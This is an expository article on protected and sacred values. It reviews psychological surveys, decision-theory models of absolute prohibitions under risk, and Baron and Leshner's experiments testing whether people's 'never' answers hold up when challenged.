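# Measuring whether sacred and protected values are truly non-negotiable

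## What protected and sacred values are

Psychologists call a value protected when its holder says that nobody may give it up for any benefit, however great. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), 58 percent of fifty Philadelphia students said that clear-cutting an old-growth forest was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Survey respondents have taken the same stand on child labor, selling organs, exporting toxic waste to poorer countries, and spending more on a son's education than on a daughter's.

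According to *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, researchers first encountered refusals to name a price when they asked the public to put money values on things that no market sells, such as a nature reserve. Some people replied that no amount would be enough. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have since tried to find out how literally to take such answers.

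### Protected and sacred

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, defined protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Their definition concerns what an individual refuses to trade. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that members may not compare it with ordinary goods, let alone exchange it for them. Sacred values need not be religious, and their examples include racial equality for social democrats and individual autonomy for radical libertarians.

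A sacred value rules out taboo trade-offs, which exchange the sacred thing for an ordinary good such as money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observed that people are offended even to be asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country is worth. Tetlock and colleagues explain that a parent who names a price has already failed as a parent, whatever she then decides, because "to compare is to destroy." People do accept weighing one sacred thing against another, as when deciding which of two dying children gets the only available organ. This is called a tragic trade-off. Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, describes a protected value as the stricter notion because, read literally, it rules out tragic trade-offs too. Its holder may not harm the protected thing for any reason, including to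 save other lives or other forests.

In practice the two overlap, because communities shape what their members refuse. In 1996 Lim and Baron gave a questionnaire to students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The overall share of absolute answers was about the same in each country, but the issues that drew them differed. Among the Americans, 37 percent absolutely opposed banning artworks that some people find offensive, compared with only 9 percent of the Singaporeans, whose government had banned such works. But 81 percent of the Singaporeans absolutely opposed admitting people to university because of their race, compared with 62 percent of the Americans. Lim and Baron attributed most of these differences to traditional culture and government policy.

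Both definitions concern what people profess. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community's declared policy may differ from the choices its members make, and Baron and Leshner assume that people who endorse protected values also violate them.

### The standard survey question

To find protected values, researchers usually name an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and offer three answers:

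- I do not oppose this.
- This is acceptable if the benefits are great enough.
- This is not acceptable, no matter how great the benefits.

Anyone who picks the last answer is an absolutist about that action. The middle answer is for people who dislike the action, perhaps intensely, but can imagine something that would make it worthwhile. Wordings vary a little. The strictest option in Lim and Baron's version was that the action should not be allowed "under any circumstances", which arguably covers more than benefits.

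The number of people who give absolute answers depends heavily on which actions they are asked about. Lim and Baron classed 54.5 percent of all answers as protected, but they had picked their twenty actions to provoke such answers. For logging untouched old-growth forest, the figure ranged from 51 percent in Singapore to 67 percent in Malaysia. Iliev and colleagues report that about a third of their undergraduates at Northwestern University gave the absolute answer on abortion. Individuals also differ a good deal. Of Lim and Baron's roughly 230 students, nine had no protected values on the list, and three had protected values for every action on it.

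To answer the question properly, a respondent would have to consider every benefit that felling a forest might bring, but she may think only of timber profits. Baron and Leshner compare her to someone who agrees that all apples are red without looking for counterexamples. When they asked people for counterexamples to their own protected values, some changed their answers.

### What an infinite rate of substitution would mean

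Economists describe willingness to trade by a rate of substitution, the amount of one good that exactly makes up for the loss of one unit of another. If the least a woman would accept for the loss of a hectare of forest is $2,000, her rate is $2,000 per hectare. Rates should also be consistent with each other. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) gives the example of someone who values a medical treatment at $50, or at two hours of her time, so she should value her time at about $25 an hour.

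In symbols, let U be her utility, a number that is higher for outcomes she likes better, and let F and M be the amounts of forest and money. Her rate is then

(∂U/∂F) ÷ (∂U/∂M),

the utility of a little more forest divided by the utility of a little more money. Plotted on a graph, the combinations of forest and money that she finds equally good form an indifference curve, and the rate is the steepness of that curve. If her value for the forest is protected, the ratio is infinite. No sum makes up for any loss, and, as Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, points out, there is no curve to draw.

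An infinite rate is a far stronger condition than a very high one. At $2 billion a hectare she still has a price, but at an infinite rate she would turn down any sum to save a single tree, and she should already be spending everything she has on forests. Hardly anyone lives like that. In Baron and Leshner's example, people who say they would never trade life for money will cross a busy street to collect a large check, accepting a small risk of death. Iliev and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. A parent who puts infinite value on a child's safety would presumably still not risk jail by breaking into a closed drugstore to get a thermometer. However, a refusal can also be modeled as a strict order of priorities, which would produce the same questionnaire answer.

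### The theory that protected values are rules about actions

Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from deontological rules, which require or forbid a kind of action whatever its consequences. This explanation does not require anyone to value forests infinitely. Baron's example of such a rule is "Do not destroy natural processes irreversibly." The rule forbids a person from wiping out a species but does not oblige her to prevent a natural extinction.

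Several predictions follow. One is quantity insensitivity, meaning the holder should judge a violation equally bad whether it is small or large, since destroying one species breaks the rule as surely as destroying a hundred. Another is agent relativity, meaning the holder cares about her own part in the violation as well as the result. Baron and Spranca tested this with the last share in a special stock offer from an offending company. If the respondent declines, someone else will buy the share, and the price will not move either way, so a person who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to decline. The holder should also see the rule as a moral obligation that binds even people who do not recognize it. With some further assumptions, Baron and Spranca expected her to get angry at proposed trade-offs and to deny, out of wishful thinking, that any trade-off is necessary.

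In their five studies, all of these properties correlated with resistance to trade-offs. The studies compared different values within the same person, so a general habit of giving stern answers cannot explain the correlations. A wish to look committed cannot fully explain them either, because they appeared even when participants could not tell the experimenters which value they were answering about.

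Lim and Baron's data separate absolutists from ordinary opponents, which allows a further check. The figures below are averages over the twenty actions.

| Predicted property | Statement, in short | Not opposed | Opposed, not absolutely | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent relativity | Owning any investment in those who do this is wrong | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| Moral obligation | It would be wrong even where everyone approves of it | 40% | 62% | 87% |
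| Moral obligation | People must try to stop it, whatever they believe | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Denial of trade-offs | Those who call it necessary are serving themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Quantity insensitivity | It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Anger | Thinking about it makes me angry (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The quantity row is the hardest to explain by strength of feeling. If absolutists were simply the most fervent opponents, they should have been the most likely to agree that more violations are worse, but they were the least likely. The gap is modest, since over a third of the absolute answers came with agreement that doubling the number makes things worse, and only half of ordinary opponents agreed. Baron's explanation for the agreement among absolutists is that a person can hold a rule against the act and also care about the result in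 an ordinary, tradable way.

Evidence on harmful acts and omissions is less consistent. In a scenario from Ritov and Baron's *Protected Values and Omission Bias* (1999), which Bartels recounts, opening a dam would kill two species of fish downstream and save twenty upstream. People with a protected value for the fish were especially reluctant to open it, which fits a rule of "do no harm". But Tanner and Medin's *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004) also gave people environmental scenarios with a choice between acting and not acting, and found that those with protected values tended to prefer acting. They seemed to feel a duty to step in. A duty is still a rule about action, so the finding is consistent with Baron and Spranca's theory, but it counts against the idea that protected values are mostly prohibitions. Iliev and colleagues argue that people with protected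 values care about both acts and outcomes, and that whichever they are attending to at the moment influences their answer more.

If the theory is even partly right, a survey question about the price of a forest may reveal little about how much respondents value it. Accepting money for the loss of the forest is itself an action, and Baron suggests that respondents hear the question as a request for their consent. Those who answer "no amount" would then be refusing to take part in the deal.

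### What absolute answers do to a collective decision

Governments that weigh the costs and benefits of a project often need a money value for things like forests. A common method is to ask people how much extra tax they would pay to keep a forest, then average the answers. Suppose 999 people would pay $20 each and one person says the forest has infinite value. The average is then infinite, whatever the other 999 people answer.

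Refusals of this kind show up most clearly when a survey asks how much compensation people would accept for a loss, because what people can pay is limited by what they own. When asked what they would pay, some objectors write "zero" because they think nobody should put a price on nature. The same conviction can therefore be recorded as an infinite value or as zero. Survey designers call such replies "protest responses" and try to avoid them, for instance by naming a sum and asking for a yes or a no.

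Using the median would avoid the infinite average. Baron rejects this approach when the aim is to do the most good overall, because the median shows which side would win a referendum without accounting for how much each voter cares.

Absolute values are even harder to handle when they conflict. Baron's example is the yew tree, the source of a cancer drug. Some people hold that nobody may sacrifice the trees, and others that nobody may deny patients the drug. If both values are infinite, we cannot tell which is larger. Doubling the number of people who defend the trees would not change the analysis, since twice infinity is still infinity. Baron finds this unreasonable, because someone who is indifferent between two options and then gets an additional reason for one of them should prefer it. Treating the two convictions as rules does not resolve the conflict either, because every available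 choice breaks one of them. Mediators in environmental disputes face the same deadlock, and Baron and Leshner add that some parties claim an absolute value purely as a bargaining ploy.

Baron and Leshner argue that people who act against one of their values may regret the action and keep the value, so breaking a stated absolute is not enough reason to dismiss it. People may also want public decisions to follow "the values they hold on reflection". Some proposals for advanced AI similarly aim to serve people's idealized values, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. The designers of such a system would have to decide what to do with "never cut the forest". They could give it a heavy weight, say a million points, in which case a cure worth two million would still justify felling. Or they could make it a hard constraint, so that the system discards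 any plan that fells the forest before comparing benefits. Bartels calls rules like this exclusionary, because they exclude the reasons for breaking them. If the designers treat a real absolute as a weight, the system will give up the forest for a large enough benefit. Treating a hasty survey answer as a constraint would bind everyone to the answer of one person who didn't think of a cancer drug, and adding a second constraint, that patients must have the drug, could leave the system with no acceptable plan.

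## Kinds of preference that can look absolute

At least six kinds of preference can lead someone to say that no benefit would ever justify an act, and they differ in what they imply about risks, amounts and conflicts. For example, two people might both say this about felling an old-growth forest. One might ban camp stoves there because a stove could start a fire, while the other might allow stoves and be willing to fell the forest herself to save twenty others.

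### Infinite disutility

The most literal possibility is that losing the forest is infinitely bad. Economists and philosophers usually analyze risky choices with expected utility theory. To evaluate an action A, they multiply the utility of each outcome O that might result by its probability, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

The best action is the one with the highest total. If losing the forest has a utility of minus infinity, a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it contributes 0.0000001 × (−∞), which is still minus infinity. No finite benefit can make up for that, so the best action is to get rid of the stoves.

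Treating a loss as infinitely bad also makes every risk of it equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient who will otherwise die. All three cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously pick the safest. But if a death is infinitely bad, every drug has an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does doing nothing, so the doctor may choose any of these options. Two deaths are also no worse than one. Someone who treated the loss of a forest as infinitely bad would show quantity insensitivity, but she would also have no reason to save one of two burning forests if the other was sure to burn down.

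### Lexical priority and the continuity axiom

Lexical priority means ranking options by one value first and using all others only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

Smith models it by giving each outcome a pair of numbers instead of one. A death is (−1, 0), and n mild headaches are (0, −n). Outcomes are compared by the first number, and by the second only when the first numbers are equal, so a death is worse than any number of headaches even though neither number is infinite. For a risky action, he averages each number separately over the possible outcomes. The doctor's drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the safest one ranks highest. Two deaths, at (−2, 0), are worse than one.

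However, lexical priority is just as strict about tiny risks. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.0000001, 0) and staying home scores (0, −1). Most people would make the drive, but lexical priority ranks staying home higher because its first number is higher, and would do so even if a million friends had headaches.

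This strictness breaks the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. Under the axiom, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, there is some probability p at which the second is exactly as good as a gamble with a p chance of the first and a 1 − p chance of the third.

Suppose the best outcome is a painless evening, scored (0, 0), the middle one is a headache, (0, −1), and the worst is a death, (−1, 0). The gamble then scores (−(1 − p), 0). For any p below 1, its first number is negative, so the gamble is worse than the headache. At p = 1, the gamble is a painless evening, which is better than the headache. No value of p makes the gamble and the headache equally good, as the axiom requires. Infinite values typically violate the axiom too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under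 Uncertainty*.

The axiom holds for ordinary finite values. If a headache is −1 and a death is −1,000,000,000, the gamble and the headache are equally good when the chance of death is one in a billion. A one-in-ten-million chance of death has an expected value of −100. Someone with these values would refuse to run that risk to cure one headache, but would run it to cure 101. So refusing a tiny risk for a trivial benefit does not show that a person's value is absolute.

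A preference can break the axiom and still be coherent. Smith points out that people who give up continuity can keep the theory's other axioms, and that lexicographic rankings like the one above can represent their preferences. He also doubts that rationality requires continuity, since many people think nobody should risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds.

### A rule about one's own acts

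A person may also refuse to fell the forest because she thinks that kind of act is wrong, even though she doesn't rank the forest above everything else. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a constraint. She first rules out every option of the forbidden kind, then chooses among the rest by their consequences.

A constraint does not require anyone to minimize the number of acts it forbids. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that someone who accepts a constraint against killing may not kill an innocent person even when that is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would want as few killings as possible and so might have to commit one. Giving innocent lives lexical priority would lead to the same answer as the consequentialist's. The constraint and lexical priority look identical if the only question is whether to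 kill someone for money.

Rules about acts cannot settle a choice when they forbid every option. If a ranger must burn either a small grove or a large one to stop a fire, a rule against destroying trees forbids both, so she needs another basis for choosing between them.

### A high fixed cost for the first violation

A finite cost can look absolute if most of it falls on the first violation. Let the cost of n violations be

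C(n) = K + cn, for n of 1 or more, and C(0) = 0,

where K is now the large fixed part and c is the smaller cost of each violation. A forest might work like this, because it is untouched only until the first tree falls. If K is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000, felling one tree costs $1,001,000 and felling a hundred costs $1,100,000. A hundred times the damage adds only about 10 percent to the cost, so someone with this preference could easily tell an interviewer that the number of trees makes no difference.

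She does have a price, though, and it is low for small risks. She would accept a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a single tree for about ten cents. Her resistance also collapses after the first tree is gone, and she would let the next one go for $1,000.

### A ban on one kind of exchange

Some people refuse a particular kind of payment. A parent may miss a weekend with her children to help a friend move house, but turn down cash for missing the same weekend. In economic terms, she has a finite rate of substitution between the weekend and some goods, but will not state one for money.

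A refusal like this need not reflect how much the thing is worth to the person refusing. Suppose a woman would give up a forest to build a hospital, but would not build the same hospital if it cost more than $50 million. Together, these choices imply that the forest is worth at most $50 million to her. She may still refuse to sell it for $60 million because she objects to the sale itself.

Baron and Leshner distinguish "in-kind" trades, such as species for species, from "out-of-kind" trades, such as species for human lives. When their participants could think of a benefit that would justify violating a protected value, they most often named more of what the value protects, though earlier questions about in-kind trades may have suggested this answer. Researchers who offer only money would miss this flexibility.

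### An overstatement or a bargaining pose

Finally, the answer may be inaccurate. The respondent may place an ordinary, finite value on the forest but say "never" because she has not thought of a benefit that would change her mind, or has thought of one and dismissed it as unrealistic. Baron and Leshner describe a more considered version, in which someone grants that exceptions exist but thinks people are so bad at recognizing them that nobody should ever try. Their example is political terrorism. Most terrorists believe they serve the greater good, but in hindsight almost none have, so a person who cares only about consequences might still say terrorism is never acceptable.

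A negotiator may know her price and say "never" in order to raise it. Baron and Leshner note that people almost expect exaggeration at the start of a negotiation. Bluffers and people who answer carelessly both put a finite value on what they say they would never trade. Asking for counterexamples may change a careless answer, but a bluffer has already thought of them and is more likely to give way when the deal is about to collapse.

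### Can an absolute prohibition cope with risk?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone could consistently live by an absolute prohibition, since nearly every act carries some risk of violating it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. Someone who believes it is absolutely wrong to shoot a person who endangers others by accident must decide how sure of the skier's intent a rescuer has to be before shooting.

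If any chance of a mistake makes shooting wrong, the same standard will forbid almost everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a person who believes she must never break a promise. Anything she does might break a promise she has forgotten, so every action is forbidden to her. If shooting is wrong only when a mistake is certain, the prohibition will almost never apply, since almost nothing is certain.

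The obvious compromise is a cutoff. For example, shooting might be absolutely wrong if the chance of innocence is above 10 percent, while below that level the benefits can justify it. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has a 9 percent chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either skier, whether or not she shoots the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent, so she may not shoot both. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong."

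Huemer argues that every view with lexical priority faces this problem, including views about which goods to pursue. Suppose that creating an artistic masterpiece matters more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. A donor has $20,000, enough to support two artists, and each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the cutoff. Each $10,000 gift is a mistake on its own, because the money should go to the poor. But together the two gifts raise the chance of a masterpiece above the cutoff, so the donor should make both.

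He also applies the argument to criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But any large court system that convicts without certainty will punish some innocent people, and its founders know this. If courts added up the risks over the whole series of trials, as an absolutist might propose, the standard of proof would have to rise with every conviction. If each jury counted only its own past risks, jurors who had once convicted a defendant with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty to convict again, while first-time jurors would need only 95 percent.

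Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the cutoff by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces at most a 9 percent chance of wrongful death, which is too low to give either a decisive objection. Nobody faces the combined 17 percent chance, so the rescuer may shoot both.

This handles the original case, but Huemer shows that views of this type can lead to terrible choices. A soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent noncombatant. Or the soldier can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people. A 10 percent cutoff rules out shooting the brother but allows the missile strike, because no resident of the ten cities faces more than a 10 percent chance of death.

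Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, adds that the original inconsistency returns when all the risks fall on the same person. If a patient needs three treatments, each with a 4 percent chance of harming her, each risk is below the cutoff, but the chance that at least one treatment will harm her is about 11.5 percent. The reply also doesn't apply to many protected values, because a forest or a painting is not a person with a complaint. Someone who wants an absolute ban on destroying forests therefore needs another way to handle risk.

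Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, offer one that uses ordinary expected utility theory. Smith illustrates this kind of approach with headaches whose harm adds up more and more slowly. One headache is −1, two are −1½, three are −1¾, and the total approaches −2 without reaching it. If a death is −2, it is worse than any number of headaches, yet nothing is infinite and a small chance of death has only a small cost. (With these toy numbers a 1 percent chance of death costs 0.02, much less than a headache. A serious version would make the first headache far smaller compared with a death.)

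The drawback is that the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing, although it hurts as much as the first person's. Lee-Stronach answers in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the moral value of doing good can depend on not having done wrong to achieve it. If someone tortures a child to make a society happy, that happiness does little or nothing to justify the act. This answer suits cases of wrongdoing better than it suits a plain choice between saving a life and curing headaches.

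The proposal matters for interpreting experiments. Baron and Leshner argue that anyone who would accept a small risk to a forest in return for some benefit should also accept the forest's certain loss for a large enough benefit, unless the utility of the benefit has a maximum. Under the proposal it does have a maximum, so a person with such values can consistently allow the camp stoves and refuse every offer for felling the forest.

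Absolutists can also keep lexical priority while ignoring very small chances. If they ignore chances below one in 50 million, they can treat a drive with a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone as safe and decide whether to go based on the friend's headache. Baron and Leshner suspect that ordinary people do something similar, which might explain why many of their participants accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of violating a protected value. But such a limit is hard to apply consistently. Smith imagines a pile of indistinguishable painkillers, one of them poisoned. In a pile of 100 million, the chance of handing over the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore. So is the chance of handing over any other particular pill, and someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have nothing left to consider. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes because they would be abnormal, whatever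 their probability.

Lee-Stronach's formal results help explain why cutoffs keep causing problems. Suppose a theory forbids acts for their own features, without comparing them to the alternatives, and tolerates some risks but not others. He proves that the theory must use some kind of cutoff, and that it can then permit each step in a series while forbidding the series as a whole. When every available act is over the cutoff, the theory also gives no reason to choose the least wrongful one. An absolutist can avoid both problems by comparing options, for instance by choosing the act with the least expected wrongdoing and using the good it does only to break ties. This is lexical priority again, under which the slightest difference in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any amount of good.

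### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontologists hold that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but that a large enough benefit can justify it. Psychologists measure a person's threshold as the largest harm they would cause to prevent a given larger harm. Someone who would kill one person but not two to save a thousand has a threshold of one, while an absolutist has a threshold of zero.

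Huemer favors a view of this kind because it makes risk easy to handle. If the reason against certainly killing an innocent person has a finite weight W, the reason against an act with a probability p of killing one has weight p × W. Suppose W equals a thousand lives and shooting the skier would save ten. If the skier has a 9 percent chance of being innocent, the reason against shooting has a weight of 90 lives, which outweighs the ten saved. If the chance is half a percent, the weight is five lives, and the rescuer should shoot. With two such skiers, the reasons against shooting add up to ten lives and the benefits to twenty, so shooting both is also right.

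Threshold deontologists avoid the inconsistency only if they weigh risks in this way. If they keep a cutoff for probability, the case of the two skiers is a problem for them too. Lee-Stronach reports that Jackson and Smith extended their criticism to threshold deontology in 2016.

A threshold deontologist may sincerely believe in a rule against felling a forest and still think a large enough benefit would justify breaking it. When asked, she may well overstate her view by answering "not acceptable, no matter how great the benefits", because no benefit she can think of is nearly large enough.

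### What each kind of preference predicts

The table below shows what someone who consistently held each preference would do. In the conflict test, she can destroy one forest to save twenty, or do nothing. In the unavoidable case, she must destroy either one forest or twenty. The fixed-cost column assumes that she considers a loss equally bad whoever causes it.

| Test | Infinite disutility | Lexical priority | Rule about own acts | Fixed first cost | Ban on selling | Overstatement or pose |
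|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny risk, useful benefit | Refuses | Refuses, unless she ignores tiny chances | Depends on the risk her rule allows | Accepts | Refuses money, accepts other benefits | Accepts |
| Larger amount | No worse | Worse | No worse | Slightly worse | Worse | Worse |
| Conflict with a value of the same kind | Indifferent | Destroys one | Does nothing | Destroys one | Destroys one | Destroys one |
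| Unavoidable violation | Indifferent | Destroys one | Has no permitted choice | Destroys one, with a weak preference | Destroys one | Destroys one |
| Hypothetical money | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts more than K + cn | Refuses | May refuse at first |
| Symbolic concession | No effect | No effect, unless it serves the higher value | No effect, unless it changes what the act is | Little effect | May soften the refusal | May let a bluffer back down |
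| Real stakes | Refuses any sum | Refuses any sum | Refuses any sum | Accepts more than K + cn | Refuses any sum | Accepts a large enough sum |

Offering money cannot distinguish between infinite disutility, lexical priority, a rule about one's own acts and a ban on selling, because people with any of these preferences would refuse. Someone who faces a fixed initial loss would also refuse any offer too small to make up for it, and no experimenter can offer every possible sum. To distinguish lexical priority from a ban on selling, a researcher could offer something other than money, such as a cure for cancer.

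No single test reliably distinguishes a fixed first cost from an overstatement, because the respondent has a finite price in both cases. The researcher would have to give her time to think of counterexamples, then ask her price for one tree and for a hundred. If the price for a hundred is only slightly higher, a fixed cost is the better explanation.

Infinite disutility is also hard to tell from a rule about one's own acts that tolerates no risk. In either case, a person would refuse the tiny risk and the money, and judge larger violations no worse. Even the conflict test may fail to separate the two, because a person who is indifferent between destroying one forest and losing twenty may well do nothing. Asking what she would pay to stop somebody else from felling the forest would help. If she considers its loss infinitely bad, she should give everything she has, whereas a rule about her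 own acts does not oblige her to pay anything.

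## Asking people directly and then challenging the answer

The simplest way to find out whether people overstate when they say "never" is to ask them for an exception. Baron and Leshner cite an older survey in which 89 percent of Americans agreed with free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29 percent would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan speak on public television. These answers can be consistent, because someone can believe in free speech without thinking it includes airtime. To avoid this ambiguity, Baron and Leshner asked people to come up with their own exceptions.

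Seven experiments involved a total of 362 people, most of them students. In the first four, participants were asked for counterexamples. The fifth set protected values against each other, and the last two made the harm unlikely or small.

### Asking for counterexamples

For the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students for about 20 minutes each. She read out 13 actions, such as eating tuna when tuna boats kill many dolphins, and 57 percent of the answers were absolute. She then told the students that some of these might not really be protected values and asked them to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable.

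The students thought of a benefit as a counterexample to 53 percent of their absolute answers, but they changed only 23 percent of those answers, or about 10 percent of all absolute answers.

Students tended to find exceptions more often for actions that fewer of them had ruled out. Only 28 percent gave the absolute answer about tuna, and they found an exception 79 percent of the time. For a company dumping trash in a river, 90 percent gave the absolute answer, and only 40 percent of them could think of an exception. The figures for water pipes containing lead were almost the same. These low rates may reflect the actions themselves more than the students' values. A company can nearly always put its trash somewhere else, so it is hard to think of a large benefit that depends on using the river.

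It is odd to name a benefit that would make an action acceptable and then repeat that no benefit would. Two answers may have been too few to express what the students thought. So in the second experiment, Baron and Leshner gave 50 people online a list of ten statements about each action and let them tick as many as they liked. Six named something that would make the action acceptable, such as saving a human life, and the other four gave different reasons why the action was unacceptable.

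Even with all these options, participants said in 38 percent of cases that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. Excluding cases in which the same person also ticked an exception lowers the figure to 34 percent. In 28 percent of cases, participants called the action unacceptable as a general rule but wanted exceptions "if we are sure enough." They took the more sophisticated positions in only 13.5 percent of cases, saying that the exceptions never happen in the real world or that people are too bad at recognizing them to be trusted with them.

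In the third experiment, 46 people filled in the questionnaire, were challenged to think of a real-world exception for each action they had not called acceptable, and then answered everything again. They found exceptions for 34 percent of the challenged answers. When they found one, they dropped the answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they didn't.

Despite this, the overall share of protected values fell only from 57 to 54 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. (These figures are higher than the 38 percent above because they include people who called an action unacceptable but wanted exceptions.) Some of the answers that nobody had challenged became absolute the second time, which partly offset the effect of the challenges. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the challenges lowered the share by about ten percentage points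 and that changes in the other direction raised it by six or seven.

People's answers therefore change when they are asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. This is a problem for any study that challenges only the absolute answers, because those answers can only become less absolute, and some would have done so without the challenge.

The fourth experiment dealt with this by including unchallenged answers for comparison. Sixty-three people answered questions about eight issues twice. In between, some looked for counterexamples on all eight, some on four, and some on none. Among those challenged on four, protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent on the challenged issues and barely changed on the others (46 to 47 percent). So the challenge changed answers, but only on the issue in question. People who had just thought of a reason to fell a forest, for example, did not go on to look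 for a reason to kill dolphins.

Baron and Leshner also tracked 51 individual absolute answers. In 18 cases, participants could not think of an acceptable trade and kept their answer. In the other 33, they could think of one, and they dropped their answer in 17 of those cases. Participants therefore kept 34 of the 51 answers, including 16 they had just contradicted.

Some of those 16 may be less inconsistent than they look. In 11 of them, the exception was an in-kind trade, such as one species for several. A person could see this as a tragic trade-off and take the question about "benefits" to mean profits and conveniences.

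The instructions also put some pressure on participants. Before asking for counterexamples in the fourth experiment, Baron and Leshner told them that people might be able to imagine large enough benefits if they tried. Some participants may have changed their answers to be helpful, so the changes are slightly weaker evidence that their values were negotiable, and the refusals are stronger evidence that they were not.

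### Conflicts between protected values

In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined negotiating a budget as president of the United States. They first judged cuts to ten programs, including famine relief in Africa, enforcement of laws against sweatshops, and the preservation of paintings in the National Gallery. They then faced pairs of cuts that set either two of their protected values or two of their ordinary values against each other.

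People handled both kinds of pair in much the same way. They gave one program priority in 53 percent of the conflicts between protected values and 57 percent of the other pairs, and preferred to cut some of each in 35 and 45 percent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 66 percent of the conflicts between protected values, people called neither cut morally wrong. They called both cuts wrong, a true deadlock, in only 7 percent.

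People seemed reluctant to admit that their protected values could conflict. They said that "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23 percent of cases involving protected values, compared with 12 percent for ordinary values.

This experiment is weak evidence against absolutes, partly because Baron and Leshner used a loose definition to get enough conflicts. They counted a program as protected even if the participant's only objection was that cutting it might start a slippery slope. Participants said they could not imagine any acceptable cut in only 29 percent of cases. Also, choosing between famine relief and cancer surgery for the poor is a tragic trade-off, and someone might make that choice calmly and still refuse to give up either program for a tax cut.

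### Small risks and small amounts

In the sixth experiment, 49 people played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms were stomach aches or deaths among one in a million people who ate it, the extinction of one wild plant, and the extinction of several plants and the animals that eat them. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Participants rated each pairing of a harm and a benefit at 16 combinations of probabilities.

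Participants then chose statements describing their view of that pairing. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even then. Under their strict definition, the participant also had to say that the wheat, or risking the harm, was immoral. The table shows how often people approved the wheat.

| Chance of harm | Benefit certain: not protected | Benefit certain: protected | Benefit certain: strictly protected | 10% chance of benefit: not protected | 10% chance of benefit: protected | 10% chance of benefit: strictly protected |
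|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% | 38% | 49% | 13% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 25% | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 17% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 17% | 13% | 1% | 0% |

In 43 percent of protected cases, participants accepted a tiny risk in return for a certain benefit. They would never have done so if these values were absolute and they treated every risk as a violation. People also gave protected answers more often when the benefit was cheaper wheat and higher profits in the United States (30 percent of cases) than when it was less child malnutrition (19 percent).

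The same table also shows a lot of refusal. At the lowest risk and with a certain benefit, participants still turned the wheat down in 57 percent of protected cases and 62 percent of strict ones. Once the risk reached one in a thousand, they turned it down in about 90 percent of protected cases. (The strict figures come from only 12 people, so the 17 percent near the bottom may reflect just a couple of them.)

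Baron and Leshner suspect that people treated the smallest risks as zero, which could explain much of the top row. It is a poor explanation for the few who accepted a one-in-ten chance of harm. It also does not easily explain why approval in protected cases fell from 43 to 13 percent when the chance of a benefit fell to 10 percent, because someone who thinks there is no risk has nothing to lose by approving, even if the benefit is unlikely. However, people without protected values also became much less willing to approve, so participants may have disliked approving a product that would probably do nothing.

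The seventh experiment varied risk and quantity separately. Fifty-two people considered ten harms, such as the decay of a museum painting or the painful death of a dolphin in a tuna net. The number of occurrences ranged from 1 to 125, and the risk from one in ten million to one in ten. This time the statement defining a protected value explicitly ruled out risk, allowing the policy "only if there is no chance of any harm." People with protected values still accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

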